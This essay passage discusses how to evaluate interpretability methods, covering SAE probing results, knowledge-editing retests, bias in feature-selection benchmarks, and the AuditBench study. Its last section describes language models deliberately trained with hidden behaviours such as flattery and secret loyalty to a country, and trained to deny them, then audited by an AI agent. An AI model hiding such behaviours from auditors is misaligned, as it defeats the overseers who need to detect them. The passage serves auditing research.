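A method with a low average can still be useful if it works where the others fail. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, devised a test for this that they call the "quiver of arrows". It asks whether someone who already has several methods gains anything from one more. They applied it to probing, which means training a classifier on a model's activations, with 113 datasets:

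1. Train five standard kinds of classifier, with ten settings for each.
2. For each dataset, choose the classifier that does best on validation data and record its score on separate test data.
3. Add classifiers built on SAE features to the choice and repeat step 2.
4. Compare the two test scores.

With plenty of training data, step 3 chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This can happen because validation scores are partly luck, and each added option is another chance for a lucky score. Choosing by test score would have hidden the drop, because an extra option could then never lower the result. SAEs also brought no overall gain when training data was scarce (as few as two examples) or when one class was much rarer than the other.

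Kantamneni and colleagues used test scores to decide which SAE settings to include, which slightly favoured SAEs. They also worked with layer 20, where the standard classifiers did best, and this may have put SAEs at a disadvantage. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post by the two lead authors, pointed out that a concept might need only a few SAE features at another layer, and suggested letting every method choose among several layers. According to the reply, the choice of layer favoured the baselines somewhat but probably didn't make a big difference.

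The project's early results were more favourable to SAEs, but its conclusion changed as the baselines got better. In an earlier post, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels answered the question of what SAE probing is good for with "Absolutely something!" They later added that the results had become "substantially more negative". Ordinary classifiers worked as well even in the case studies that had excited them most. When they extended the test to several tokens at once, SAE classifiers improved, but a better baseline removed most of their advantage.

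The same test would work for editing. Suppose researchers have a toolkit of three methods: a weight editor, fine-tuning and a prompt. For each of the 400 edits, they try all three on a few practice questions and use whichever does best, which gives 240 successes. SAE features make only 160 of the edits, but 40 of those are ones the toolkit missed. If the researchers always chose the right method, adding SAE features to the toolkit would raise the total from 240 to 280, or from 60 to 70 per cent. If the practice questions often led them to choose the wrong method, the gain could disappear, as it did in probing.

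An SAE can also help without making the edit itself. *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (2026) used an SAE to choose which layers should receive a weight change from fine-tuning, which significantly improved five of seven subjects. Filtering the weight change through the SAE's features instead significantly improved none. A test of a toolkit should therefore allow combinations of methods.

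### Why an outsider should choose the tasks

The case for an independent organiser rests partly on older evidence from feature selection, the field of machine learning concerned with choosing which columns of a data table a model should use. These features are unrelated to SAE features. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, examined 28 papers on the subject from 1994 to 2025. On average, each new method beat all of its chosen rivals on 78 per cent of the datasets in its paper.

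New methods won on about 87 per cent of datasets in papers with four datasets or fewer, but on about 70 per cent in papers with ten or more. The numbers of datasets, rival methods and new methods together explained a third of the variation in how often new methods won. This could be because researchers pick tests that suit their method. It could also be because papers have used more datasets over time, and existing methods are harder to beat in a mature field.

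Ebiele and colleagues also say that results are "more mixed" when independent researchers test the same methods, but their study doesn't compare developers' own tests with independent ones. The best example they cite is from a neighbouring field. A 2022 retest by Shwartz-Ziv and Armon found that older methods based on decision trees beat neural networks designed for tabular data, even on the datasets from the papers that introduced those networks.

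Only six of the 28 papers included the most obvious baseline, which is to use every column without feature selection. Ebiele and colleagues' own figures show that the new methods in those six papers beat this baseline on 74 per cent of the datasets, which contradicts their conclusion that most new methods can't beat it. Leaving the baseline out is still a striking omission, similar to that of editing papers that never try a prompt.

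Suresh and Hariharan retested AlphaEdit on the three models its developers had used and reproduced the original efficacy scores to within half a point on CounterFact and two points on zsRE. On five other models, efficacy on CounterFact ranged from 45 to 99.8 per cent, so the original choice of models made the method look more dependable than it is. AlphaEdit failed on two of the five, but a software problem may partly explain the failure on Phi-3, because the unedited model gave near-random probabilities in the same test.

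Suresh and Hariharan also went beyond the 3,000 edits at which the original tests had stopped. After 5,000 edits, efficacy had fallen to 48 or 49 per cent on all four models they tested. That result is hard to interpret, because GPT-J was back at 98 per cent after 10,000 edits, and they leave open whether the recovery is real.

### What a fixed list can't test

A list of edits goes out of date. WikiFactDiff, which Liu, Zhong and colleagues used for SCAN, lists facts that changed between January 2021 and February 2023. They used it on models released in 2024 and 2025. The training data for these models probably included many of the new facts, so some edits would have inserted facts the models already contained. CounterFact ages more slowly because its answers are false, but people have been developing editors on it for four years. Drawing a new random sample from a growing pool, say once a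 year, would help with both aging and overuse, but it would make scores from different years harder to compare.

Blind auditing can measure discovery, which a predetermined edit set can't. The organisers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and the auditors have to find out what it is. As with a predetermined edit set, the answer exists before the test starts.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, partly with techniques from a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, into four models, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model not to admit to it. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. An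 audit succeeds if any guess describes the behaviour, and each combination of tool and model gets 16 audits.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model writes the first words of many of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that look inside the model helped on the easiest type, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 46.9 per cent with such tools and 40.2 per cent without a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping, because the agent rarely used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn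 it into a guess.

This counts against the argument that SAEs are most useful for discovery, but it tests only one way of using them. The tool showed the agent the most active features on 50 generic prompts. If a model favours a certain country only in conversations about politics, generic prompts may never activate the feature that would reveal this. The developers of the tools also practised on 12 of the models, and the published results include behaviours from that group. A stricter test would let an SAE team build its own tool using some behaviours, score it only on others, and give the teams that only talk to the model the same number of practice audits.
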